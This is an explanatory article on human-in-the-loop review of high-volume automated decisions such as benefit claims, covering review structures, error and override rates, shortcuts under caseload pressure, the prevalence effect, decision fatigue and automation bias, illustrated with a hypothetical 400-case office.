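# Human Review of High-Volume Automated Decisions: Shortcuts, Automation Bias, Training and Audit

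## What a human review step is meant to do

Human-in-the-loop review is a step in an automated process at which a person must accept or change a machine's recommendation before it takes effect. Employers use it when software ranks job applicants, insurers when software assesses claims, public agencies when software works out who qualifies for a benefit, and technology firms when a program writes code. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed survey of the evidence on AI risks, gives a similar definition, in which people keep the authority to decide because they review and approve actions before a system carries them out (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Organisations hope to combine the speed and low cost of software with a person's ability to notice when it has gone wrong. Whether they succeed depends on what the reviewer manages to do with each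 case, and when there are hundreds of cases a day, the reviewer may do little more than click to approve them.

An application for a housing benefit, for example, arrives with payslips, a tenancy agreement and perhaps a letter. Software processes the parts of the file that exist as data and recommends paying or refusing the claim, sometimes with a score or a line of explanation. A reviewer then sees the recommendation and some of the evidence on a screen. The rest of the evidence may be in an attachment, or not in any file. The reviewer accepts or changes the recommendation, and the applicant is sent either money or a refusal letter. The reviewer usually sees the software's recommendation before forming their own judgment, which leaves room for automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the available evidence warrants.

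### Before the decision, for some decisions, or afterwards

Some organisations have a person review every case before the decision takes effect. The main alternatives are to review only selected cases or to check decisions after they take effect. People use "human in the loop" loosely for all three.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish two kinds of human review by asking what happens if the reviewer does nothing. In a gate, every case needs approval, so no decision is issued. If a benefits reviewer is off sick, the claims pile up. In a switch, the reviewer only holds a veto, so the machine's recommendation goes through by default. If the reviewer is off sick, the claims go out as the software recommended. A widely used scale of automation from 2000, by the engineering psychologists Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, places these arrangements on neighbouring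 rungs, as if the veto were just slightly more automated than the approval. Baum and Laux think the difference is one of kind, and that seems right, since it determines who is harmed by a reviewer's inattention. The test concerns only structure, though. A mandatory sign-off remains a gate however routine it has become. By this definition, a person who clicks "approve" on everything without considering whether it is right is still in the loop, even though they oversee nothing. This habit is usually called rubber-stamping.

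Review of selected cases mixes the two. A rule picks out some claims for a person to review, for example those above a certain sum or those where the software's confidence is low, and lets the others through. The reviewer is a gate only for the claims the rule picks. The check therefore depends on the selection rule, because no person sees an error in a claim that the rule passes over. For the same reason, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), does not accept ad hoc spot checks as meaningful human involvement, the legal test of whether a person, and not only a machine, took the decision. The ICO's draft guidance in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026; ADM stands for automated decision-making) explains that some decisions would go unchecked.

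Checking after the fact means that someone looks through decisions that have already taken effect, such as last week's, or a sample of them. The checker can reopen a claim, and can get the software or the office's instructions changed, but cannot stop a refusal letter that has already arrived. Baum and Laux point out that if the office holds back a batch of decisions until someone reviews it on Friday, that is still review before the event, only with a delay.

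*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classifies these arrangements as in, on or over the loop. It rates approval of each decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, and the one that turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises. Review of aggregate performance works at any volume but detects harm to individuals late. The paper recommends combining the arrangements according to the stakes, with case-by-case approval for decisions above a certain value or about vulnerable people. The rest of this discussion concerns case-by-case approval, since that is where organisations most often claim that a person has looked at the case.

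### Four outcomes and three rates

A recommendation is right or wrong, and the reviewer accepts or changes it. There are thus four things that can happen.

| | Reviewer changes it | Reviewer accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is wrong** | Error caught | Error missed |
| **Recommendation is right** | False override | Correct recommendation accepted |

Judging whether a recommendation is wrong takes a standard independent of the software, and the natural one is the decision that the organisation's own rules require on the true facts of the case. The table also assumes that a case has only two possible answers, pay or refuse, so that changing a wrong recommendation makes it right. When the decision is an amount of money, a reviewer can notice that the software's figure is wrong and still replace it with another wrong figure.

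Three rates follow, and they are easy to confuse:

- The *catch rate* is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer detects.
- The *override rate* is the share of all recommendations that the reviewer changes, rightly or wrongly.
- *Error prevalence* is the share of recommendations reaching the reviewer that are wrong.

Prevalence is the share of cases in the queue that contain errors, so it does not measure the reviewer's performance. It can also differ from the software's general error rate. An office that sends only doubtful cases to a person will normally give that person a queue with a higher share of errors.

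The catch rate is the closest figure to what most people mean when they ask whether review works, but it depends on more than the reviewer's diligence. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat successful error detection as depending on how detectable the errors are, the overseer's ability to identify them, and whether the available interventions are effective. If the software misreads a payslip and the screen shows only the misread figure, even a careful reviewer cannot detect the mistake from the screen. A low catch rate in such an office reflects the information on the screen as much as the reviewer's work.

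Telling reviewers to be more suspicious is not enough either, because a reviewer who starts to overturn anything that looks odd will catch more errors but also reject more correct recommendations. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, a law review article on how regulation uses human reviewers, observe that the frequencies of different errors are linked, so a classifier tuned to find more of the cases it is meant to detect will typically raise more false alarms too. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a problem of signal detection, a branch of psychology that separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how ready they are to say "yes". A reviewer can become readier to override recommendations without getting any better at telling good ones from bad.

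### The office with 400 cases

In a hypothetical office, one reviewer must approve or change 400 benefit recommendations in a seven-hour day. That allows an average of 63 seconds per case, with no time for a break, a phone call or a slow computer. A claim that needs ten minutes takes the time allotted to between nine and ten cases.

Only 2% of the software's recommendations are wrong, or 8 of the 400 it makes each day. If the errors are spread evenly, one turns up about every 52 minutes, and nothing distinguishes it from the correct recommendations around it.

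Suppose the reviewer approves everything. Then 392 of the 400 final decisions are right, an accuracy of 98%, and the reviewer has caught none of the 8 errors. The office would have had exactly the same result with the reviewer's chair empty. Other ways of spending the day look like this:

| What the reviewer does | Errors caught (of 8) | False overrides (of 392) | Catch rate | Override rate | Final decisions that are right |
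|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Changes 8 recommendations, all of them correct | 0 | 8 | 0% | 2% | 96% |
| Catches most errors but overturns some correct recommendations | 6 | 20 | 75% | 6.5% | 94.5% |
| Makes no mistakes | 8 | 0 | 100% | 2% | 100% |

A manager who ranked these people by accuracy would put the one who never looks at a file second, ahead of a colleague who finds three quarters of the errors. Because only 8 recommendations are wrong and 392 are correct, this colleague's false overrides outnumber their catches even though they wrongly reject only about 5% of the correct recommendations. Review raises accuracy above the software's own level only when the reviewer catches more errors than they introduce, so a reviewer who catches 6 can make at most 5 false overrides in the day.

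The third reviewer does not necessarily do more harm than good. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but Crootof and her co-authors note that different kinds of error often differ in seriousness. If the 6 catches kept families from losing their rent money, and the 20 false overrides gave small payments to people who narrowly failed to qualify, the office may well prefer this reviewer to the one who approves everything. It should not prefer this reviewer if the false overrides wrongly refused people payments. Judging the reviewer therefore requires knowing what the mistakes were, which a single accuracy percentage does not show.

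The rate at which reviewers agree with the software is no better as a measure. A faultless reviewer accepts 98% of recommendations, but so does one who changes 8 at random and misses every error. A reviewer who approves everything scores only two percentage points higher. Because high agreement is expected both when good software meets a good reviewer and when nobody is reading, it can justify suspicion but can't establish on its own whether the review is adequate. The ICO took roughly this position, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). It wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who both routinely agree with a system and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs.

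Part of the difficulty is that an ordinary log records only what the software recommended and what the reviewer did. That is enough to calculate the override rate, but the catch rate also requires the right answer in each case, which somebody has to establish independently. The 8 errors in the invented office are known only because the example stipulates them. A real office with the same log would see 400 approvals and no sign of the errors.

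### What review is for besides catching errors

The reviewer's role so far has been to filter decisions. Organisations and legislators also want other things from human review, and Crootof, Kaminski and Price distinguish nine roles. Some have little to do with the quality of decisions. A person may be there to slow a system down, to preserve a job, or as a token sign that somebody has done something about the risks of automation. Their first recommendation to policymakers is to say which role they want the human to fill, because otherwise nobody can assess whether the human is filling it. Three of the roles matter particularly for decisions about people.

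One purpose of human review is to bring in facts that the software lacks. Crootof and her co-authors give the example of a program that calculates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. That is reasonable for most patients but not for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a physician who knows the patient can adjust the estimate. The software made no mistake on the data it had. In a benefits office, the equivalent might be a claimant whose income looks too high because the payslips include a final month's pay from a job that has since ended. A reviewer can account for this only if they learn about it from a letter in the file or a telephone call, and 63 seconds leaves little time for a call.

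Unfairness between groups is harder for a case reviewer to correct. If software wrongly refuses one group of claimants slightly more often than another, each refusal may look normal, so even a conscientious reviewer is badly placed to catch the problem. Gaube and colleagues assign this problem to what they call systemic oversight, in which someone examines decisions in aggregate over days or weeks and can have the system retrained or redesigned.

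Review is also supposed to make someone responsible. Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that others may legitimately hold the reviewer responsible if the reviewer has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Without these, the reviewer becomes what Elish and Hwang call a "liability sponge", taking the blame for a failure that other people designed or bought. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) raises a similar concern about scapegoating, since failures are often outside the reviewer's control. In the office with 400 cases, every decision carries one reviewer's name. That reviewer probably did not have enough time to meet the condition, and the file does not mention the manager who set the caseload.

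Finally, human review is meant to give claimants a chance to contest a decision. A claimant who receives reasons can answer them, and a person can in principle give reasons that respond to the claimant's own account, which software often cannot do. But a review step before the decision does not by itself give the claimant a hearing, because the claimant may not know that it is taking place. The draft guidance in the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) separates *human involvement*, which happens while the organisation is making the decision, from *human intervention*, which a person can request after a significant decision that was solely automated. A person who requests intervention can also supply information that the organisation missed. Either safeguard can fail while the other works. An office might catch all 8 of its errors and still offer no usable route for a claimant who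 disputes one of the other 392 decisions. Or it might handle appeals carefully but have a reviewer who approves everything, so that errors come to light only when the people affected have the knowledge and energy to complain.

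## Why large caseloads lead reviewers to take shortcuts

A reviewer with 63 seconds per case cannot read every file, so they look for rules that let them skip most of the reading. They might accept every recommendation with a high score, or open the attachments only when the rent looks odd. A *shortcut* is any rule that lets a reviewer decide a case without examining the evidence the case calls for. Even diligent, well-trained reviewers may adopt one, because a heavy caseload leaves little time for checking and accurate software makes errors so rare that a check seldom finds one. Long hours may also wear reviewers down, although the well-known evidence for this is weaker than commonly believed.

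### Whether a check is worth the effort

Suppose a reviewer is deciding whether to spend three minutes on a file before approving it. Let *p* be the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *h* the chance that the check would find the error, *L* the loss that the reviewer would bear if the error went out, and *c* the cost to the reviewer of checking. The check pays the reviewer only if

*p × h × L > c*

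In the invented office *p* is 0.02. If *h* is 0.8, and *L* and *c* are both in minutes of the reviewer's time, a three-minute check is worthwhile for the reviewer only when 0.016 × *L* exceeds 3. A missed error must therefore cause them more than about 188 minutes of trouble. *L* can include a bad conscience as well as a reprimand, so a reviewer who cares about claimants will check more than one who doesn't. But if nobody ever traces an error back to the reviewer, only their conscience contributes to *L*.

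Quotas raise *c*. Three-minute checks on all 400 files would take 20 hours. A reviewer who did these checks for a full seven-hour day would get through 140 files and find two of the 8 errors on average, with no time left even to click through the other 260. Under a quota, the reviewer must take each minute spent on one file from another file or work into the evening. If worry about falling behind makes each minute count double, *c* is 6 and *L* must exceed 375 minutes.

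*L* is low because most of the harm falls on someone else. Suppose the phone calls, borrowing and worry caused by a wrong refusal are equivalent to a family losing 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours. If the family's loss is counted in full, a three-minute check is worth 32 minutes on average and is a good use of time. If the reviewer bears only a twentieth of the loss, the same check is worth 1.6 minutes to them, so they are better off skipping it. Even when the reviewer and the family agree on the facts, the reviewer has less reason to want the check. This problem comes from how the office has arranged the work, and urging the reviewer to be careful does little to change it.

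The chance of error also varies between files, which makes shortcuts attractive. Suppose that 100 of the 400 files contain handwritten payslips, and that 6 of the day's 8 errors are among them. For those files *p* is 6%, and *L* needs to exceed only about 63 minutes. For the other 300, *p* is about 0.7%, and *L* must exceed more than nine hours. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each handwritten file and 24 seconds on each of the rest will finish on time and catch about 5 of the 8 errors, far more than if they spread their attention evenly. But if the pattern changes, such as when a software update fixes the handwriting problem and introduces a new one elsewhere, the reviewer will be looking in the wrong place and will have little chance of finding out, because they no longer read the other files.

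*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) develops this reasoning more fully by treating checking as a search that a person can stop at any point. It assumes that the chance of an error remaining unfound falls exponentially as the search goes on. In its worked example, an error takes five minutes on average to find and ten to repair, while one that gets through takes up ten hours of someone's time, often someone other than the reviewer. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. At the invented office's error rate of 2%, the same assumptions imply checking each file for a little over four minutes, which would find 58% of the errors, compared with 19% for a 63-second check.

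Lijo also shows that, as long as checking is worthwhile, a worker who knows the true error rate and minimises total cost lets errors through at the same rate however good the software is. When the software improves, the worker checks less, which saves time but leaves the final error rate unchanged. The final work improves only when errors become so rare that the worker stops checking altogether. This result depends on the exponential curve, and Lijo tested his predictions on AI reviewers, so it remains a hypothesis about people. It still suggests why an office that buys more accurate software should not expect its reviewers to keep catching the same share of errors.

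Reviewers act on what they believe *p* to be, and an ordinary office gives them little help in estimating it. Someone who has approved thousands of recommendations without hearing of a problem may conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the software rarely makes mistakes.

### Experiments on effort

People do seem to weigh effort against reward roughly as the inequality implies. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke et al., 2022) reports five studies in which 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The researchers varied the difficulty of the maze, how hard the AI's explanation was to follow, and the payment for a correct answer. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easy to follow and when accuracy paid more. Explanations also led people to accept fewer wrong answers in difficult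 mazes but not in easy ones, presumably because following the explanation took much less work than solving a difficult maze. The researchers conclude that accepting wrong answers is a strategic choice and not an inevitable feature of human thinking. However, a maze has all its evidence on the screen, and a wrong answer does nobody serious harm.

An experiment by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), reported in *Bias in the Loop*, resembled office work more closely. The researchers recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for paid study participants, and showed each of them ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and participants had to mark the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves so that they knew which were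 wrong. Half of the participants, chosen at random, also had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect.

The researchers measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure. People who had to type in a correction marked fewer figures as incorrect, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Overall accuracy was 68% with this requirement and 66% without it, and a regression that accounted for participants' characteristics found no difference. In their results section, Beck and colleagues call the tendency to save work by under-reporting errors "weak", which seems right, though their abstract describes it more strongly.

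Even so, the extra work was tiny, since participants only had to type a number they had probably already found. A benefits reviewer who disagrees with the software may have to recalculate the award, write down a reason and get a supervisor's agreement, while approval takes one click. If the write-up takes ten minutes, it hardly changes whether opening a file is worthwhile under the inequality. The reviewer spends the ten minutes only in the 1.6% of cases where the check finds an error, so the required *L* rises from about 188 to about 198 minutes. The write-up matters more to a reviewer who has already looked and suspects that something is wrong but isn't sure. That reviewer is much more likely to have to spend the ten minutes, and can avoid doing so by approving the case.

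To avoid this, the experimenters suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct them, so that calling a figure wrong takes no more work than calling it right.

In this experiment, half the participants knew that the most accurate 10% would receive a bonus of £0.75 on top of their £1.95, but they did no better than the rest. In the maze studies, by contrast, higher pay for accuracy led people to accept fewer wrong answers. One possible reason for the difference is that the bonus barely changed *L*, since a one-in-ten chance of 75 pence is worth less than 8 pence. Beck and colleagues favour another explanation, that participants were already trying about as hard as they could. Whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong also made no difference, so participants do not appear to have settled on a view of the AI early and then stopped checking. Those with a favourable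 attitude to AI did miss more errors, which fits automation bias.

The experiment also gives an idea of how much *h* can vary. Participants spent about 55 seconds on each table, close to the invented reviewer's 63 seconds. They caught 82% of errors with wrong digits and about 77% of those with a figure from the wrong year or category. They caught 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions, although the rules were printed at the bottom of every screen. A benefits office should expect a similar pattern, since a transposed digit in a rent figure is much easier to find in a minute than a misapplied rule about who counts as a member of the household.

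### Why rare errors are easy to miss

Participants who had to type in corrections caught fewer errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. This suggests they became less willing to override figures, not worse at telling correct figures from incorrect ones. Signal detection theory quantifies this distinction and explains how a reviewer can read every file attentively and still miss most of the errors.

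A simple model assumes that each file leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. For correct recommendations, suspicion is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Wrong recommendations have a higher mean and the same standard deviation. The distance between the two means is the reviewer's *sensitivity*, *d'* ("d-prime"). At a *d'* of 0, the reviewer cannot tell correct recommendations from wrong ones. At 2, the reviewer can tell them apart fairly well, but some correct recommendations still look more suspicious than some wrong ones. The reviewer overrides a recommendation when suspicion passes a threshold, called the *criterion*. A higher criterion means fewer false overrides but also fewer wrong recommendations caught.

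To make as few mistakes as possible, the reviewer should override a recommendation only if it is more likely to be wrong than right. This puts the threshold at

*d'*/2 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)/*d'*

where *p* is again the share of recommendations that are wrong. When half of them are wrong, the second term is zero and the threshold is 1. When 2% are wrong, the odds are 49 to 1 in favour of any given recommendation, and the threshold rises to about 2.9. For a reviewer with a *d'* of 2, the results in a day of 400 cases are as follows.

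| Share wrong | Aim | Catch rate | Errors caught | False overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Fewest mistakes | 84% | 168 of 200 | 32 of 200 |
| 2% | Fewest mistakes | 17% | 1.4 of 8 | 0.6 of 392 |
| 2% | A miss counts as 49 false overrides | 84% | 6.7 of 8 | 62 of 392 |

The reviewer has the same ability in every row. When 2% of recommendations are wrong, their catch rate falls to 17% because even a suspicious-looking file is usually correct. After a full day of attentive reading, they end up with about 7.3 mistakes, compared with 8 if they had approved everything. They override only 0.5% of recommendations, so in a log they look much like a reviewer who never opens a file.

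If a miss counts 49 times as much as a false override, the weighting exactly cancels the odds of 49 to 1, the threshold returns to 1, and the catch rate returns to 84%. But the reviewer then makes about 62 false overrides a day, and only about one override in ten is right. A manager who checked the overrides would mostly find mistakes, and colleagues might reasonably conclude that the reviewer was bad at the job.

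A higher *d'* would let the reviewer catch more errors without making more false overrides. To catch 84% of the errors at 2% prevalence while still making the fewest possible mistakes, the reviewer would need a *d'* of about 4, twice what they have, and would then make fewer than one false override a day. Being more suspicious could not raise *d'*, but seeing clearer evidence on the screen could.

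### The prevalence effect

The example describes what an ideal reviewer would do. Experiments on visual search show that real people also miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools among other objects on a noisy background, as a stand-in for screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. When the researchers mixed targets of different frequencies, people missed 11% of the common ones, 25% of the rarer ones and 52% of the very rare ones. In a later version by the same group with X-ray images of bags, people missed 20% of targets at 50% prevalence. At 2% prevalence, which matches the error rate in the invented office, they missed 46%.

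The mixed version matters for office work because some kinds of error are rarer than others. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes the same pattern in data from a smartphone game. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An overall error rate can therefore be misleading. If 2% of recommendations are wrong and one in twenty of those involves a misread tenancy agreement, that mistake appears in 0.1% of cases, or about twice in a five-day week. A reviewer may be good at catching wrong incomes but almost never notice a misread tenancy agreement.

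Training doesn't seem to remove the effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested screeners who had just completed their training. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, they examined five sets of X-rayed bags, and only the fourth contained many guns, knives and bombs. The screeners detected a larger share of the threats in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where threats were rare again. The threshold rises when errors are rare, but a run of frequent errors can evidently lower it for a while.

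Radiologists show a similar pattern in their ordinary work. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* reports a study in which Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. Prevalence may not explain the whole difference, because people may try harder in a test session for other reasons. But the cases were the same, so unusually difficult images cannot explain the higher miss rate in the clinic.

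Reviewers of benefit files compare documents more than they search images as X-ray readers do, so studies of comparison tasks are useful. In *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison amongst forensic science trainees*, trainees were better than novices at judging whether two prints matched, but the proportion of matching pairs affected both groups equally. When 90% of pairs matched, both groups made more false matches. *You shall not pass*, a study of fake identity documents, found that people made more errors on whichever type of case was rarer, even with an 80/20 split. Neither task involves working out someone's entitlement from several documents, so assuming the effect is as large in benefit reviews is an extrapolation.

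*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons in 29 publications, gives the best estimate of the effect's size. When targets were rare, observers became much less ready to report one. Their criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology, but their sensitivity did not change reliably. The professionals in the sample did not differ detectably from the novices. The true average shift may well be smaller, because the largest shifts came from small studies, which may mean that weaker results went unpublished, and the researchers could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* compared radiologists with novices and found the effect in neither group.

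Rarity also affects how long people look. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of baggage screening, reports that as targets become rarer, searchers look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there. So a reviewer has one threshold for calling something an error and another for giving up the search. A quota directly encourages reviewers to give up sooner, since every early "nothing wrong here" brings them closer to finishing the queue. In the laboratory, habit also plays a part. Someone who has pressed the same key dozens of times in a row may press it again before they have finished thinking, and reviewers could make the same slip with an approve button.

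Raising the stakes for rare errors helps somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when all earned the same. But when the rarer targets earned more, frequency still influenced search more than reward did. Telling reviewers that misses are 49 times as bad as false overrides may therefore not shift their thresholds far enough to match that ratio.

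### When reviewers doubt a run of identical answers

A reviewer's threshold depends on how rare they think errors are, and feedback can shape that belief. Caruso and colleagues found a considerably larger shift in threshold in studies where observers were told after every image whether they had been right. Observers who are repeatedly told that nothing was there come to expect nothing. Most benefits reviewers get no such feedback, so the laboratory results may overstate how far their thresholds rise. In some classification tasks without feedback, the threshold falls instead. As real examples become scarce, people begin to count milder cases as examples, which is called *prevalence-induced concept change*. A reviewer who has seen no serious errors all morning might start to treat a slightly unusual rent as a serious error.

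*Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) studies deferred cases, which software passes to a person because its confidence in them is low. Its findings fit this possibility better than they fit the prevalence effect. The paper first shows that deferral can produce a lopsided queue. On a set of chest X-rays in which one diagnosis made up about 3% of the training images, three deferral methods with an overall target of deferring 10% of cases sent between 38% and 48% of the cases with that diagnosis to a person. The software has low confidence in cases that were rare in its training images, so the person gets a disproportionate share of them.

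The researchers then recruited people to classify galaxies, and analysed the results of 226 of them. Each person saw 150 images and had to decide whether each galaxy was smooth. Smooth galaxies made up 50% of the images for one group, 90% for a second and 10% for a third. People did worse on the common type, the opposite of what we would expect if they simply missed whatever was rare. Accuracy on smooth galaxies was 62% among people who saw mostly smooth galaxies, 72% in the balanced group, and 79% among those who rarely saw one, although the last two figures did not differ significantly.

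Pesenti and his co-authors favour an explanation they call the *test-taker's effect*. A student who has answered "B" to five questions in a row begins to doubt the fifth answer, because such runs are unusual on tests, and may change it even though it was right. Participants in the lopsided groups behaved somewhat like this. The longer their run of identical answers, the more likely they were to be wrong when they switched, and the balanced group did not show this pattern. The researchers looked for it only after seeing the main result, and they describe the evidence as inconclusive. They also gave participants no feedback, so prevalence-induced concept change could explain the same data. In both explanations, people become too ready to give the rare answer.

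The invented office differs from the galaxy task in important ways. Its reviewer sees a recommendation before deciding, errors make up 2% of the queue rather than 10%, and a reviewer who has heard that the software is 98% accurate will not expect an even split. But if a similar effect occurs there, it will appear as false overrides. With 392 correct recommendations in the queue, each additional percentage point of false overrides adds about 4 wrong decisions a day, so two points would reduce accuracy about as much as missing all 8 errors. Rare errors can therefore lead reviewers either to miss errors or to override correct recommendations. Which they do probably depends on what they have been told about the error rate and whether they ever learn that they were right.

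### Time on task

People often use "fatigue" to mean two different things. The *vigilance decrement* is a decline in how well people detect occasional signals the longer they keep watch. *Decision fatigue* is a supposed decline in the quality of people's choices after they have made many, typically a drift towards the easiest or safest option. Someone who monitors a radar screen for hours could experience a vigilance decrement without having made any decisions.

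The vigilance decrement is not easy to apply to case review. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments use brief signals, while in medical screening the image stays in view until the expert moves on. A benefit file also stays on the screen, so a reviewer whose mind wanders for ten seconds can still check the payslip afterwards. A person with a veto over decisions that go out automatically is more like the radar operator, because a lapse can let an error through permanently. Tight deadlines reduce this difference, since a reviewer who has lost ten of their 63 seconds may move on without making up the time.

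Neither of the experiments above found that people got worse with time, but neither lasted long enough to settle the question. In the galaxy study, accuracy stayed flat across the three blocks of 50 images. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that ten tables may be too few for fatigue to appear. A reviewer who handles 400 files a day, day after day, has a much longer task than the participants in either experiment.

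Decision fatigue became well known largely through a 2011 study of Israeli parole hearings by Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a food break. The natural reading was that tired or hungry judges defaulted to refusal as the safe option. If that were right, a case's place in the queue could affect the decision as much as the contents of its file.

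Critics soon pointed out that the order of the hearings was not random. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard reported that prisoners without a lawyer tended to come last before a break and won less often anyway. The original researchers replied that the pattern remained after they controlled for legal representation. Glöckner later showed by simulation that scheduling could produce part of the decline. Favourable rulings took longer, so a judge who avoided starting a long case just before lunch would end the session with a run of refusals even if they weren't tired. These objections don't rule out fatigue, but an effect this large in data of this kind is poor evidence for it.

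A larger field study, reported by Andersson and colleagues in 2025, found no evidence of decision fatigue in judgments by staff at a national medical telephone service. Because telephone advice differs from benefits review, and some offices have heavier caseloads, this result does not rule out fatigue among benefits reviewers. But nobody should assume a decline over the day without evidence.

A rise in approvals late in the afternoon may reflect the deadline as well as fatigue. Suppose a reviewer with 400 files and seven hours starts carefully and spends 90 seconds on each of the first 200. That takes five hours and leaves 36 seconds for each of the rest. The reviewer would probably approve more files and catch fewer errors in the afternoon even without being tired. A break would help a tired reviewer, but it would leave this one with even less time per file.

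## How a machine's recommendation sways the reviewer

Automation bias can affect reviewers who have all the time they need, because a recommendation changes how they read the evidence as well as how much of it they read. Lack of time explains why a reviewer leaves an attachment unopened, but not why one who opens it and finds a letter contradicting the software still approves the recommendation. Experiments have found automation bias in students, pilots and radiologists, though its size varies widely, and some studies of experts doing their usual work find little or none.

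### From first sight to approval

Suppose the software in the invented office recommends refusing a claim because the household's income is £40 a week above the limit. The reviewer sees the refusal and the income figure before opening the file. Instead of working out the income from the payslips, the reviewer only has to decide whether the figure looks wrong, which is easier and less thorough. Psychologists call the pull of a first figure or answer on later judgement *anchoring*. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, report that people rely on a recommendation more when they see it before forming their own view.

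The recommendation also affects where the reviewer looks. The payslips at the front of the file support a refusal, and a letter in an attachment explains that one of the jobs has ended. A reviewer who expects a refusal and finds payslips that justify one has little reason to go on looking. This is a form of *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes.

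The letter can fail to change the decision because the reviewer never opens it, or because the reviewer reads it and gives it too little weight. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on five studies of how people use automated aids, treats these as competing explanations of why people follow wrong instructions. They call for different responses, since moving the letter to the first screen would help a reviewer who never opened it but would do much less for one who read it and discounted it.

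Repeated success then reduces checking, because each success makes an error seem less likely and the next check less worthwhile. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI before running a larger experiment. One described checking the system's work at first, then no longer checking once it seemed to be working well. Another became more careful again after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

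If the software is right 98% of the time, a reviewer who knows this can check its recommendations less without being biased. The reviewer is biased when the software's good record leads them to discount evidence in a particular file that should change their mind. Many experiments cannot distinguish this bias from justified reliance on the software.

### Commission and omission errors

A reviewer makes a *commission error* by following a machine's wrong recommendation, and an *omission error* by missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Refusing the claim above, with the letter in the file, is a commission error. It is an omission error to pay a claim with no tenancy agreement because the software, which normally warns of missing documents, gave no warning. An office can easily overlook omission errors because nothing on the screen prompts the reviewer to disagree.

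Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, measured both kinds in a simulated flight task, and Skitka's report to NASA gives the details. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had a computerised monitor that announced these events and what to press. The researchers told this half that the monitor could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

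The monitor failed on 12 of the 100 events. It gave no alert for six of them, and students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of these six (41%), while students who had never had one missed 0.18 (3%). For the other six, the monitor gave a wrong instruction. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions (65%), although the correct information was on the screen. Only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all of them.

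The 3% figure makes the experiment persuasive on omission errors. The events were not especially hard to see, and the joystick task kept both groups equally busy, so the difference came from having a monitor. The experiment did not allow the same comparison for commission errors, because someone without a monitor has no wrong instruction to follow.

However, students with the monitor did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They responded correctly to about 11 more of the 88 events on which the monitor was right and about 6 fewer of the 12 on which it failed. An aid can therefore cause automation bias and still be worth having. The abstract of the 1999 paper describes the unaided students as performing better, but this is true only of the events on which the monitor failed.

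The students followed the monitor against gauges they knew to be reliable, even though they underestimated its accuracy. When the researchers asked afterwards, the students estimated that its instructions were right 82% of the time, but the true figure was 94%. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a similar result with professional pilots in a flight simulator. Before the flight, the experimenters reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots still shut down an engine in response to a false fire message alone. In a questionnaire after the flight, the same pilots answered that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire.

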